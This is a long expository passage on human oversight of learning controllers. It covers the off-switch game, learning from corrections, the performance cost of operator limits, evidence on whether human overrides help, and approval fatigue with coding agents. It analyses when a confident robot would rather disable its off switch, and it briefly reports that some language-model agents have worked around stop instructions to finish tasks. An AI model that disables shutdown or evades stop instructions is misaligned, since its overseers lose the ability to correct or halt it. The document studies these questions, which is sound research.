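Safe interruptibility prevents a learner from working around a stop, but it also discards the information the stop gives about what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that uses this information. The robot tries to maximise the value of its action to a person, but it is uncertain what that value is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Switching off has a value of 0.

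Suppose the action is worth +10 or −10 with equal chance. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. If the robot waits and the person judges perfectly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so waiting is worth $\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 5$. If she errs with probability $p$ in either direction, waiting is worth

$$\tfrac12(1-p)\times 10 - \tfrac12\,p \times 10 = 5(1-2p)$$

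This is 4 when she errs 10% of the time and 0 when she guesses.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human judges perfectly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible. Waiting helps because her decision depends on the action's value. If stops came at random, the robot would gain nothing by leaving the off switch enabled.

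Because people make mistakes, the robot has a reason to keep its off switch only while it expects the person to err less often than it would itself. Let $q$ be the robot's probability that the action is good and $p$ the probability that the person errs. Acting is then worth $10(2q-1)$ and waiting for the person is worth $10(q-p)$, so waiting is better only if $p < 1-q$. At $q = 0.9$, acting is worth 8. Waiting is worth 8.5 if the person errs 5% of the time, but only 7 if she errs 20% of the time.

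Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, giving the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes a balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is only partly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. This is worrying for a controller that keeps learning, because more data usually make it more confident, and that confidence may be misplaced.

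One reply is that people err less when more is at stake. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, with moderate noise, a person misjudges an action worth ±1 about 45% of the time and one worth ±10 about 12% of the time. That may not hold for an engineer who has seconds to decide. Another reply is to make the robot more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating its uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but made it less useful to the person, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

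The game also covers only a single decision, includes no penalty for waiting, and makes the person the robot's only source of information about the action's value. If the robot could learn from other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, gather information from them and then decide for itself.

The slicing controller doesn't fit the game, because its reward weights are fixed and it has no estimate of how wrong they might be, so it lacks the uncertainty that gives the robot a reason to wait. The engineer's stop has to work through message routing that the controller cannot change, whatever it has learned. Software agents built on language models usually comply with stop instructions in tests, but some have worked around them to finish a task, so an instruction alone is not a reliable way to stop them.

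### Overrides as lessons

Roboticists often want the robot to learn from overrides. In *HG-DAgger*, a method from 2019, a robot acts until an expert decides to take over, and it later learns to imitate what she did. Her corrections are valuable because they start from the robot's own mistakes, which ordinary demonstrations rarely contain. But a robot that only imitates will copy every correction, whether or not it was right. Reinforcement learning from interventions also uses a reward, so the robot can learn whether a correction helped and may eventually outperform the person. HIL-SERL, a well-known example, combines human corrections with off-policy updates.

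Robots have recently learned a good deal from few corrections. Zou and colleagues built a system that lets people steer a robot with sketches, then retrained their robots on the steered runs. After two or three rounds with one policy on three tasks, success rates rose by 15.5% on average, and interventions fell from 2.86 to 1.60 per trial. When the task was putting bread in a toaster, success across three policies rose by 21.3% and interventions fell from 2.60 to 0.47.

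They trained only on successful runs that resembled expert demonstrations and didn't take too long, because steered runs can contain hesitation and detours. With 20 successful runs in each training set, the filtered set gave better results than the unfiltered one on all three tasks, and the unfiltered set made the robot's movements more jittery.

Other researchers have automated the interventions. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 8.6% higher success than HIL-SERL on five real tasks, with 57% less human intervention. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), reached an average success rate of 89.67% on five tasks while people controlled the robot for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL. Human and automated interventions together still took up 56.04% of the steps, so a program was doing most of the correcting. On some tasks that program could not produce further successful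 runs, and a person had to step in.

### What a correction shows

Human corrections are also less reliable than imitation learning assumes. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote robot operation supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. Judged by estimated future reward, their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. *Q-OIL* therefore treats corrections as soft guidance.

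A correction is better evidence of what the person preferred at that moment. When the engineer replaces 38, 4 and 8 with 30, 5 and 15, she reveals that she expected her split to be better. If we keep the sensor weight at 0.1 and use the indicator values from the earlier example, her split earns more whenever

$$w_{\text{video}} < 3\,\lvert w_{\text{urgent}}\rvert + 0.05$$

Her correction therefore rules out the video-first weights of 0.8 and −0.1, but it is consistent with both equal weights and strongly urgent-first ones. It doesn't show that 15 blocks are better than 13, because she may not have considered 13. And if she acted because of a hospital alarm test, the correction may not be evidence of her usual weights at all.

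The absence of a correction shows much less. The engineer may have approved of the proposal, missed it, had no time to respond, or thought the difference too small to bother with. Suppose 10% of proposals are bad, she looks at 2% of all proposals, and she stops 90% of the bad ones she sees and none of the good ones. When a proposal passes without an override, the probability that it is bad falls only from 10% to 9.8%. If she examined every proposal, it would fall to 1.1%. A learner can treat the lack of an override as approval only if the log records that she saw the proposal and had time to stop it.

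Even attentive people overlook some faults. Participants in *Q-OIL* tended to intervene when the robot's progress stalled, so a learner that took their silence as approval would learn to keep moving, whether or not it was doing the task well.

### Keeping exceptions from becoming habits

Suppose the engineer assigns 15 blocks to urgent messages at six o'clock on a Tuesday because the hospital is testing its alarms. The controller's 90 measurements look the same as on any early evening, so a controller that imitates her will learn to assign 15 blocks on ordinary evenings too. The training method can make this worse. Zou and colleagues draw half of each new training set from corrected runs, which helps a robot learn from a few good examples but would give the alarm test far more influence than its share of the traffic.

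The controller can still learn from that evening how 15 blocks affected the queue. An off-policy learner can use this without concluding that the engineer always wants 15 blocks, but it needs to know which action was executed. A learner that imitates her also needs to know which other situations her reason applies to.

When the engineer overrides the controller, she could indicate how long the override applies by choosing "this time only", "until the test ends" or "from now on". The software would record the effect of a one-time override without imitating it, turn a temporary override into a rule with an expiry date, and use only permanent overrides to change what the controller aims for. An override without a label should count as a one-time exception. If that is wrong, she has to repeat the correction the next evening, but if the controller wrongly learns an override as permanent, the habit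 is stored in a neural network's weights and is hard to find and remove. If she makes the same correction on ten evenings, the software can propose a standing rule and show her which past decisions the rule would have changed.

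## What operator control costs in performance

An engineer could measure how much a standing rule lowers performance by running the network with and without it and comparing the rewards. The difference is hard to interpret, however, because it also depends on how well the controller was trained and how well the override mechanism carries out the rule.

### Splitting the loss into three parts

Let $J$ be the reward a controller earns over a long period. The loss from control is then

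$$J(\text{learned}) - J(\text{overridden}) = \underbrace{[J(\text{learned}) - J(\text{best})]}_{\text{training gap}} + \underbrace{[J(\text{best}) - J(\text{best that obeys})]}_{\text{cost of the intent}} + \underbrace{[J(\text{best that obeys}) - J(\text{overridden})]}_{\text{cost of the method}}$$

"Best" is the controller that scores highest on the given reward, and "best that obeys" is the one that scores highest among controllers that always satisfy the intent. The equation always holds because the added terms cancel.

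The *training gap* is the learned controller's performance minus the best controller's, so it is zero or negative. The *cost of the intent* is the performance that even the best controller would lose by following the intent. It is zero or positive because following the intent only removes options. The *cost of the method* is the further performance lost through the override mechanism. It is also zero or positive, provided that the overridden controller follows the intent and "best" means best with all the information the engineer has.

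Suppose the learned controller gets a reward of 10, the best possible controller gets 11, and the best controller that obeys the operator's intent gets 9. The override mechanism simply deletes the forbidden part of each action, which leaves capacity unused and lowers the reward to 6. The loss is $10 - 6 = 4$, which can be split into $-1 + 2 + 3$. The $-1$ is there because the learned controller was already 1 below the best, the 2 comes from the intent, and the 3 comes from how the override changes the actions. A better way of choosing replacement actions could recover up to 3 while still obeying the intent.

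Now suppose a poorly trained controller earns 7, and a good steering algorithm raises this to 8 while enforcing the same rule. The loss is $-4 + 2 + 1 = -1$, so measured performance improves. The rule still lowers what the best controller could earn by 2, from 11 to 9. The same may have happened in the SymbXRL test with the barred user.

Performance can also rise because the reward already penalises what the rule forbids. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields on controllers that learn from a fixed dataset. The worst 1% of runs with a shield scored higher than the average run without one. Every unsafe state in these tests carried a negative reward, so a shield that kept the controller out of them also raised its score. With larger datasets, the unshielded controllers performed equally well, which suggests that the shield mainly made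 up for missing training data.

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) gives figures for all the terms. He simulates a factory that can use cheap, dirty energy or expensive, clean energy, and must keep its emissions within a budget.

| Controller | Profit | Emissions (budget 31.35 tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, no limit | 257.8 | 99.1 |
| Best, no limit | 273.0 | 104.5 |
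| Best within the budget | 186.4 | 31.35 |
| Learned within the budget | 178.4 | 28.4 |

The loss of 79.4 is the sum of −15.2 from the training gap, 86.6 from the limit and 8.0 from the method. Almost all of it comes from the limit, so a better method would recover little. Unlike a controller under human override, the last controller learned under the limit and nobody corrected it in operation. The simulation cut off the last one or two percent of the learned controllers' profits.

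### The price of one more unit

The cost of 86.6 is for the whole emissions budget. An engineer more often faces a smaller choice, such as whether to tighten an existing limit a little. A *constrained Markov decision process* provides a way to calculate the cost of that. It asks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping some other running total within a budget $q$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le q$$

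Here $c_t$ is the amount used at step $t$, such as tons of carbon dioxide. One way to solve the problem is to charge the controller $\lambda$ for each unit, so that it maximises $r_t - \lambda c_t$. If the charge is too low, the controller exceeds the budget, and if it is too high, the controller leaves part of the budget unused. The charge $\lambda$ is called the *Lagrange multiplier*. At its correct value $\lambda^*$,

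$$\lambda^* = \frac{\partial V^*}{\partial q}$$

where $V^*$ is the highest reward achievable within the budget. The multiplier is therefore the marginal price of the limit. In Rawat's factory it is 1.20, so tightening the budget by one ton costs about 1.20 in profit.

A learner can search for the correct $\lambda$ by raising it whenever usage exceeds the budget and lowering it otherwise. Rawat's learner settled at 1.40, about 17% too high, and left 2.9 tons of the budget unused. At the correct $\lambda$, those tons are worth about 3.5, which accounts for nearly half of the method's performance loss.

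The budget in this formula limits an expected total, so single decisions may go over it. For a rule that every decision must satisfy, such as a minimum number of blocks, the engineer can compare performance at two neighbouring settings to find how much is lost under the stricter one.

### A price for each intent

On the evening of the match, video needs 28 blocks, sensors 8 and urgent messages 22. The reward gives weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 to the share of each need that the network meets. Suppose the engineer has guaranteed the sensors three blocks, which leaves 25 for video. The software could then show her these prices:

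| Change | Effect on the split | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent minimum from 21 to 22 | None, since urgent messages already get 22 | 0 |
| Sensor minimum from 3 to 4 | One block moves from video to sensors | −0.0018 |
| Urgent minimum from 22 to 23 | One block moves from video to urgent messages, which don't need it | −0.0143 |

She would probably find "one block less for video, or 3.6% of what it needs" more useful than −0.0143. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes similar multipliers for software agents that search a network of facts. It sets separate limits on the number of steps, the amount of text and the size of the search, and each limit has a multiplier that shows how much accuracy the agents would gain if that limit were slightly looser.

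Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, measured what it costs to enforce a comfort limit on heating and cooling in simulated commercial buildings. Their controller chose its settings using a model of each building and was penalized for leaving the comfort band. When they lowered the penalty, the charge for energy and carbon fell by 0.22 for every 1.47 units of added discomfort, so avoiding one unit of discomfort cost about 0.15. In the benchmark they used, a unit of discomfort counts as 0.6, four times as much, so keeping the limit was worthwhile. If it counted as less than 0.15, allowing some discomfort would be better.

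The right weight also varied from building to building. A penalty slightly outperformed a hard limit on the training buildings, but did 3.9% worse on 48 new buildings and 11.6% worse in Phoenix. An engineer who copies a weight or penalty from another network may therefore protect too little. A hard limit avoids this problem because it needs no weight.

Even an accurately measured performance loss can mislead the engineer if the reward omits what the intent is meant to protect. Suppose she reserves four more blocks for devices with poor reception, such as those at the first-aid post behind the concrete stand. The software reports a loss of 0.057, all of it from video, and no benefit, because the reward has no term for how long a single message waits. The figure correctly measures how much video she gives up, but she can't judge from it whether the intent is worth having.

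This error is largest for the intents the engineer has most reason to state. If the reward already counted the delay at the first-aid post, the controller would have some incentive to prevent it without her. Rawat lists burdens, preferences and rare harms among the things a single reward can omit. She should therefore compare the performance loss with her own estimate of the harm prevented.

### How the price rises as limits tighten

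Some limits barely reduce performance because the controller can reach its goal another way. In four of the simulated tasks in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a controller with a shield still earned nearly the maximum reward. In two of these tasks, the controller had to find a bridge or a detour instead of going straight across dangerous ground. This route took longer to learn but led to the same reward. A media-streaming task had no such alternative, and safety reduced the reward.

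*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the safety budget in simulated robot tasks. In most tasks, its shield raised the reward without causing more harm on average, but in one it lowered the reward and greatly improved safety.

The most detailed curve comes from *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026). The study simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump and tested three controllers, one that plans with a model of the house and two that learn. It ran each one with twelve different weights on discomfort, then with a weight so large that it acted as a hard limit. Discomfort is measured in Kelvin-hours, where one Kelvin-hour is an hour spent one degree outside the comfort band. The table converts the results to the house's 192 square metres.

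| Step towards a stricter limit | Extra energy per Kelvin-hour avoided |
|---|---|
| Weight raised within the range 0.05 to 0.4 | 0.08 to 0.6 kWh |
| Weight raised from about 0.4 to 2 | Up to 6.5 kWh |
| From a weight of 2 to a hard limit, planning controller | 13 kWh |
| From a weight of 2 to a hard limit, learning controllers | 25 and 75 kWh |

Eliminating the last Kelvin-hours of discomfort cost over a hundred times as much as eliminating the first. A homeowner who saw this curve might well accept an occasional cool morning. The multipliers in the two learning controllers would not have shown her this tradeoff. Some discomfort was unavoidable, so they kept rising until they reached 100, the highest value the researchers allowed.

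The hard limit raised energy use by 7% in the planning controller and by about 30% in the learning ones. Even with the hard limit, the planning controller used 8% less energy than the conventional controller that came with the simulated house, and caused less than a tenth of the discomfort. These results come from one simulated house with perfect weather forecasts, so they may understate how much strict limits reduce performance in practice.

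*SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) reports a similar trade-off between protection and resource use in mobile networks. It simulates a base station that serves video, voice calls and virtual-reality games. A model predicts the delay that each split of radio capacity among these services would cause, and a safety layer replaces any split that would exceed the delay limit with the nearest one that would not. This cut violations by up to 93%. The paper also reports using up to 22% less radio capacity, but that can't be relative to the unprotected controller, which used the least capacity of all and broke the long-term delay limit in every type of test.

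The safety layer did worse when the researchers tightened the delay limit for games from 10 to 5 milliseconds. The prediction model's typical error was 4.4 milliseconds, almost as large as the new limit. With such a model, an operator has to accept either more violations of the limit or a safety margin that takes capacity from other users.

### Waiting, staff time and lost adaptation

The formula for the loss includes waiting for approval only if the clock keeps running while the engineer decides. In many simulations it stops.

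Suppose that, whenever the traffic pattern changes, the controller proposes a new split that earns 10 per minute, while the old one earns 7. The engineer takes two minutes to approve each change, so each delay loses $3 \times 2 = 6$. The total loss depends on how often the pattern changes.

| Time between changes in traffic | Average loss per minute |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.05 |
| 10 minutes | 0.6 |
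| 4 minutes | 1.5 |
| 2 minutes or less | The full gain of 3, or more |

In the last row, the traffic has changed again by the time she approves the split, and an outdated split may do worse than the old one. According to *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026), even the slower of the two control platforms in an open radio network works on time scales of seconds to minutes. Waiting for approval is therefore practical for only some of that platform's decisions.

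*Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) measures the effect of delay on robots doing tasks that they must finish within a limited time. An agent built on the language model GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0% when its computing time counted in full, 23.3% when only a tenth of it counted, and 46.1% when only a hundredth counted. This delay came from computation, but waiting for a person would use up the same limited time. Human operators who controlled the robot themselves scored 85.4% with no time discounted, so on these tasks a person would do better to take over than to approve a slow agent's proposals.

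Approval also takes staff time. At 40 seconds each, thirty requests an hour take up a third of an engineer's time. For software agents, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes measuring the share of tasks an agent completes with at most $k$ human interventions per task. Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks without help, 70 with at most one intervention and 75 with at most three. Allowing one intervention adds 20 completed tasks, while allowing two more adds only 5. Results for different values of $k$ show the trade-off between staff time and completed work. The measure assumes that people would approve the actions that led to success, so it shows how much attention approval takes but not whether people use that attention well.

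Cautious review can also discard improvements. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) estimates from a year of records that small changes to a cooling plant's settings could have saved at most 82.1 MWh. Conservative review filters reduced this estimate to 13.4 MWh. The filters may have ruled out up to 84% of the possible savings, although some of these might not have been achieved anyway.

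A controller that keeps learning can also lose some of its ability to improve. Chen and colleagues trained controllers with either a fixed penalty for discomfort, a penalty that rose while discomfort was too high, or a safety layer that corrected each action. The table shows their total loss from discomfort, energy and carbon, in thousandths, where lower is better.

| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Adjusted penalty | Corrected actions |
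|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 | 93.2 | 61.4 |
| 400,000 | 49.9 | 46.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 | 37.8 | 40.0 |
| 3 million | 47.1 | 28.0 | 57.2 |
| Part due to discomfort at 3 million | 21.2 | 1.6 | 0.13 |

Correcting the controller's actions kept people comfortable from the start, and the corrected controller performed better early in training. With longer training, its energy use and emissions got worse, and its final loss was twice that of the controller with the adjusted penalty. Chen and colleagues have not established why, but they suggest that the learning algorithm may have attributed the results of the corrected action to the controller's original proposal. The size of the effect is uncertain because the last two stages include only two runs of each method. Still, an operator who leaves a correcting shield on a learning controller should check whether the controller is still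 improving.

A limit can also stay tighter than necessary because nobody tests what lies beyond it. Hammar and colleagues address this by estimating a safe range of settings from ordinary monitoring and then widening it through small, controlled changes. On a 5G test network, their method needed as little as a tenth of the data that competing methods did. The engineer could use a similar procedure to relax a cautious limit gradually, instead of accepting the lost performance indefinitely.

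### A fair test of control

To measure these losses on her own network, the engineer should run the controller with and without overrides on the same traffic. Suppose the reward on a quiet Tuesday is 10.8 without overrides and 10.6 with them, and on a match night it is 7.1 without and 6.5 with. Overrides lower the reward by 0.2 on the Tuesday and 0.6 on the match night. If she tested without overrides on the Tuesday and with them on the match night, she would measure a loss of 4.3, most of it due to the match. Liebeskind and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every controller the same weather, occupants and comfort limits. In a network simulator, she should replay the arriving data and the radio conditions but not the recorded queues, because the queues depend on how the controller divides the blocks.

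Two more runs help separate the parts of the performance loss. Retraining a controller to obey the intent gives an estimate of the best performance possible under that intent, and running the network on the old fixed split shows how it would perform without a learned controller. The retrained controller probably falls short of the true best, so comparing the method with it will tend to understate the performance lost to the method.

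The test should include conditions that were not in the controller's training. Nagib and colleagues tested both familiar and new traffic, each with the usual delay limit and with a stricter one. A learning controller should also have time to settle after each rule change. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reward fell after some updates to a shield and recovered as the controller adapted, so a test right after a change would overstate the lasting loss of performance.

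No single measurement is enough. In one of the grid-world tests by Pranger and Könighofer, an unshielded controller reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into lava throughout its training. The engineer should record at least the following for every run:

| Measurement | What it shows | Why it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often control changes a decision | One override may matter more than a hundred trivial ones |
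| Number and size of violations | Whether the network obeyed the intent | A rule can prevent violations by stopping useful work |
| Average of the worst 1% of runs | How bad rare failures are | 1,000 runs provide only ten such cases |
| Reward | Performance by the controller's own standard | It may omit what the intent protects |
| Approval time and staff hours | What human attention costs | Quick approvals may be careless ones |

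When people approve actions or take over, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends also recording how often they edit or reject proposals, how long they need to gain competent control, and what the system does in the meantime. These tests have to run without pausing the clock. The device behind the stand should send its test message every minute in every run, so that the engineer can compare the delays at the first-aid post with the video she gave up to shorten them.

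## Whether people override at the right moments

When an engineer overrides a correct proposal, the network loses performance. This can happen often even if she is good at spotting errors. Suppose she reviews 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong. She catches 80% of the wrong ones but also rejects 10% of the correct ones. She then makes 40 good overrides and 95 bad ones, so her overrides help overall only if the average benefit of a good one is more than about 2.4 times the average harm of a bad one.

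More generally, let $p$ be the share of proposals that are wrong, $h$ the share of wrong proposals she catches, and $f$ the share of right proposals she rejects. If a caught error is worth $B$ and a false alarm costs $C$, overriding pays when

$$\frac{B}{C} > \frac{(1-p)\,f}{p\,h}$$

The table keeps her catch rate and false-alarm rate the same and changes only the quality of the controller.

| Wrong proposals per 1,000 | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Lowest $B/C$ at which overriding pays |
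|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 12.4 |

An engineer who doesn't change her override habits as the controller improves will eventually do more harm than good, unless the errors she catches are very serious. A delayed ambulance request, for example, matters far more than a few minutes of blurred video, so she may be right to override proposals that affect emergency messages even if most of those overrides are unnecessary.

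To improve, she should probably reduce her false alarms. Catching all 50 wrong proposals would lower the threshold only from 2.4 to 1.9, while rejecting 4% of the right proposals instead of 10% would lower it to 0.95.

### Merchants and judges

These rates are hard to measure, because once someone overrides a decision, nobody sees what it would have led to. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, solved this problem with an experiment at an American car parts retailer. A program flagged poorly performing products for removal from the shelves, and the company's merchants could keep them. The merchants rejected 71.24% of the recommendations, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*. For 12 months, the company followed the merchants' overrides in some stores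 and ignored them in others chosen at random.

*In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (George Mason University, 2021) reports that merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The program based its forecasts partly on each product's history, and new products had almost none. The merchants could ask suppliers, who find out early which parts are selling. The overall effect was negative because most car parts are not new.

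The random choice of stores makes this strong evidence, but only about overrides that keep a product the program would have removed. The retailer could probably have kept most of the benefit and avoided most of the loss by letting merchants override only for new products. For the engineer, the equivalent would be to override mainly in conditions the controller has rarely encountered.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. An algorithm gives them a risk score and a recommendation. By law, the judges may consider only the risk that a released defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The data cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases in one large American city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations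 to detain, or 18% overall.

A judge who jails more people will usually see less misconduct among those she releases, even if she is no better at telling who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge $j$ with the algorithm at the same release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the rate if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest risk scores. A positive difference means the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate. The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. But cases reached the judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from judges who had released nearly everyone with similar scores.

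On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better to choose their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges had similar experience to the others and overrode the algorithm about as often for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race. This suggests human oversight can remove or add bias, depending on the person. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been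 arrested for a violent offence while awaiting trial.

A court can't reserve overrides for the best tenth of its judges, because the estimates are too imprecise to identify them. A network operator would have the same difficulty with its engineers. If 30 of an engineer's 100 overrides were right, her true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 40%.

This method works for judges because the law gives them one measurable objective. If researchers judged the engineer's overrides by the controller's reward, they would count her decision to protect the first-aid post behind the concrete stand as a mistake. Even for courts, there is little evidence on when overrides improve decisions, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice that also found high override rates.

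### Worse than the better of the two

The experiments with merchants and judges each cover one profession. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Both express differences as Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

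| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Number of effects behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

People working with AI clearly did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone. The second comparison is the relevant one for an engineer deciding whether to override at all, since her alternative is to let the controller run.

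In the 2024 analysis, combining people with AI beat either alone when people were better at the task than the AI ($g$ = +0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better ($g$ = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the studies show this pattern, and the AI was right 73% of the time in both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
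| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems in that analysis, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an engineer who is worse than the controller at handling ordinary traffic would also be a poor judge of which ordinary proposals to reject.

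The averages need some care because they come from very different tasks and cover only the outcomes that researchers chose to measure. Picking the better of two measured scores also favours whichever was higher by chance, so the shortfall is probably slightly overstated. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23, but the 2026 results for newer systems don't support the idea that the problem was disappearing. However, the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated review, so it may contain errors they missed.

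The 2024 analysis found no significant benefit from explanations, while the 2026 analysis found that they were associated with larger gains over people alone. Dividing the work looks more promising. The 2026 results were better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments may explain this. In the network, the engineer could decide how much the urgent slice needs during special events, and the controller could decide everything else.

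### What makes discretion useful

The merchants and the better judges had relevant information that the algorithm lacked. To use such information well, people also need to find out whether their overrides were right, but overriding often prevents this. A judge who jails someone never learns whether he would have come back for his trial. An engineer who replaces eight urgent blocks with fifteen sees a short queue and may feel vindicated, even if eight would have been enough. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which even a rational person can keep overruling a machine indefinitely, because she collects evidence about its performance only when she acts.

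The retailer's experiment suggests a solution. With the engineer's consent, the software could ignore a random tenth of her low-stakes overrides and show her what happened. This would reduce performance somewhat whenever she was right, so she should exclude overrides that protect emergency traffic.

Useful discretion also takes time, and the braking distances of the driverless car showed how quickly time can run out. Even an engineer with plenty of time may get advice that doesn't suit her. Most recommendation algorithms look for the best decision on the assumption that people will carry it out. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead model what happens when a person follows the advice only some of the time:

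$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ is the recommended policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is what the person would otherwise do, and $\theta$ is the probability that she follows the recommendation.

In an invented example, the controller can recommend either a steady split worth 6 or a two-step plan that lets the sensor queue build up and then clears it all at once. The two-step plan is worth 10 if the engineer accepts both steps, but −20 if she accepts only the first. If she accepts the second step with probability $\theta$, the plan's expected value is $10\theta - 20(1-\theta)$, which exceeds 6 only when $\theta$ is above about 0.87. The controller should therefore recommend the steady split to an engineer who accepts 80% of proposals. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even rare deviations from an algorithm's recommendations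 can make the result arbitrarily worse than either the algorithm or the person's old practice.

People can make better decisions when algorithms are designed around how they use advice. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), participants each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. Participants who used it outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm working alone. Real hiring managers may behave differently, but the experiment shows that the losses found in the meta-analyses are not inevitable.

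### Trusting the machine too much

Errors also get through because people accept bad proposals. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was roughly 80%, but it fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. In another study, recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A more accurate controller may therefore make fewer errors but also lead the engineer to catch a smaller share of them.

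People also discount advice that is right, and the same person can make this mistake and also accept advice that is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and an engineer overrides 50. Her 5% override rate looks ideal, but she may have rejected 50 good proposals and accepted all 50 bad ones.

Over longer periods, operators who rarely make decisions may lose the ability to make them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the routine work that maintains operators' skills, but operators still need those skills when something goes wrong. Her argument fits the poor recovery from failures in the early experiment on levels of automation.

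The meta-analyses don't establish how serious skill loss is for work with modern AI. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates do not show how collaboration affects learning or skill retention over time. An engineer could guard against skill loss by dividing the blocks herself for an hour on a quiet evening, which reduces performance only slightly, or by practising match nights in a simulator. She should record how her own splits perform so she notices if they get worse.

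### Approving a software agent's commands

Software agents provide the largest body of data on how people approve individual actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Auto mode uses a classifier to review the commands instead. In August 2026, it became the default for most individual and team subscribers.

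Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if only 3% were bad. To tell whether users are careless, one has to know which commands were dangerous.

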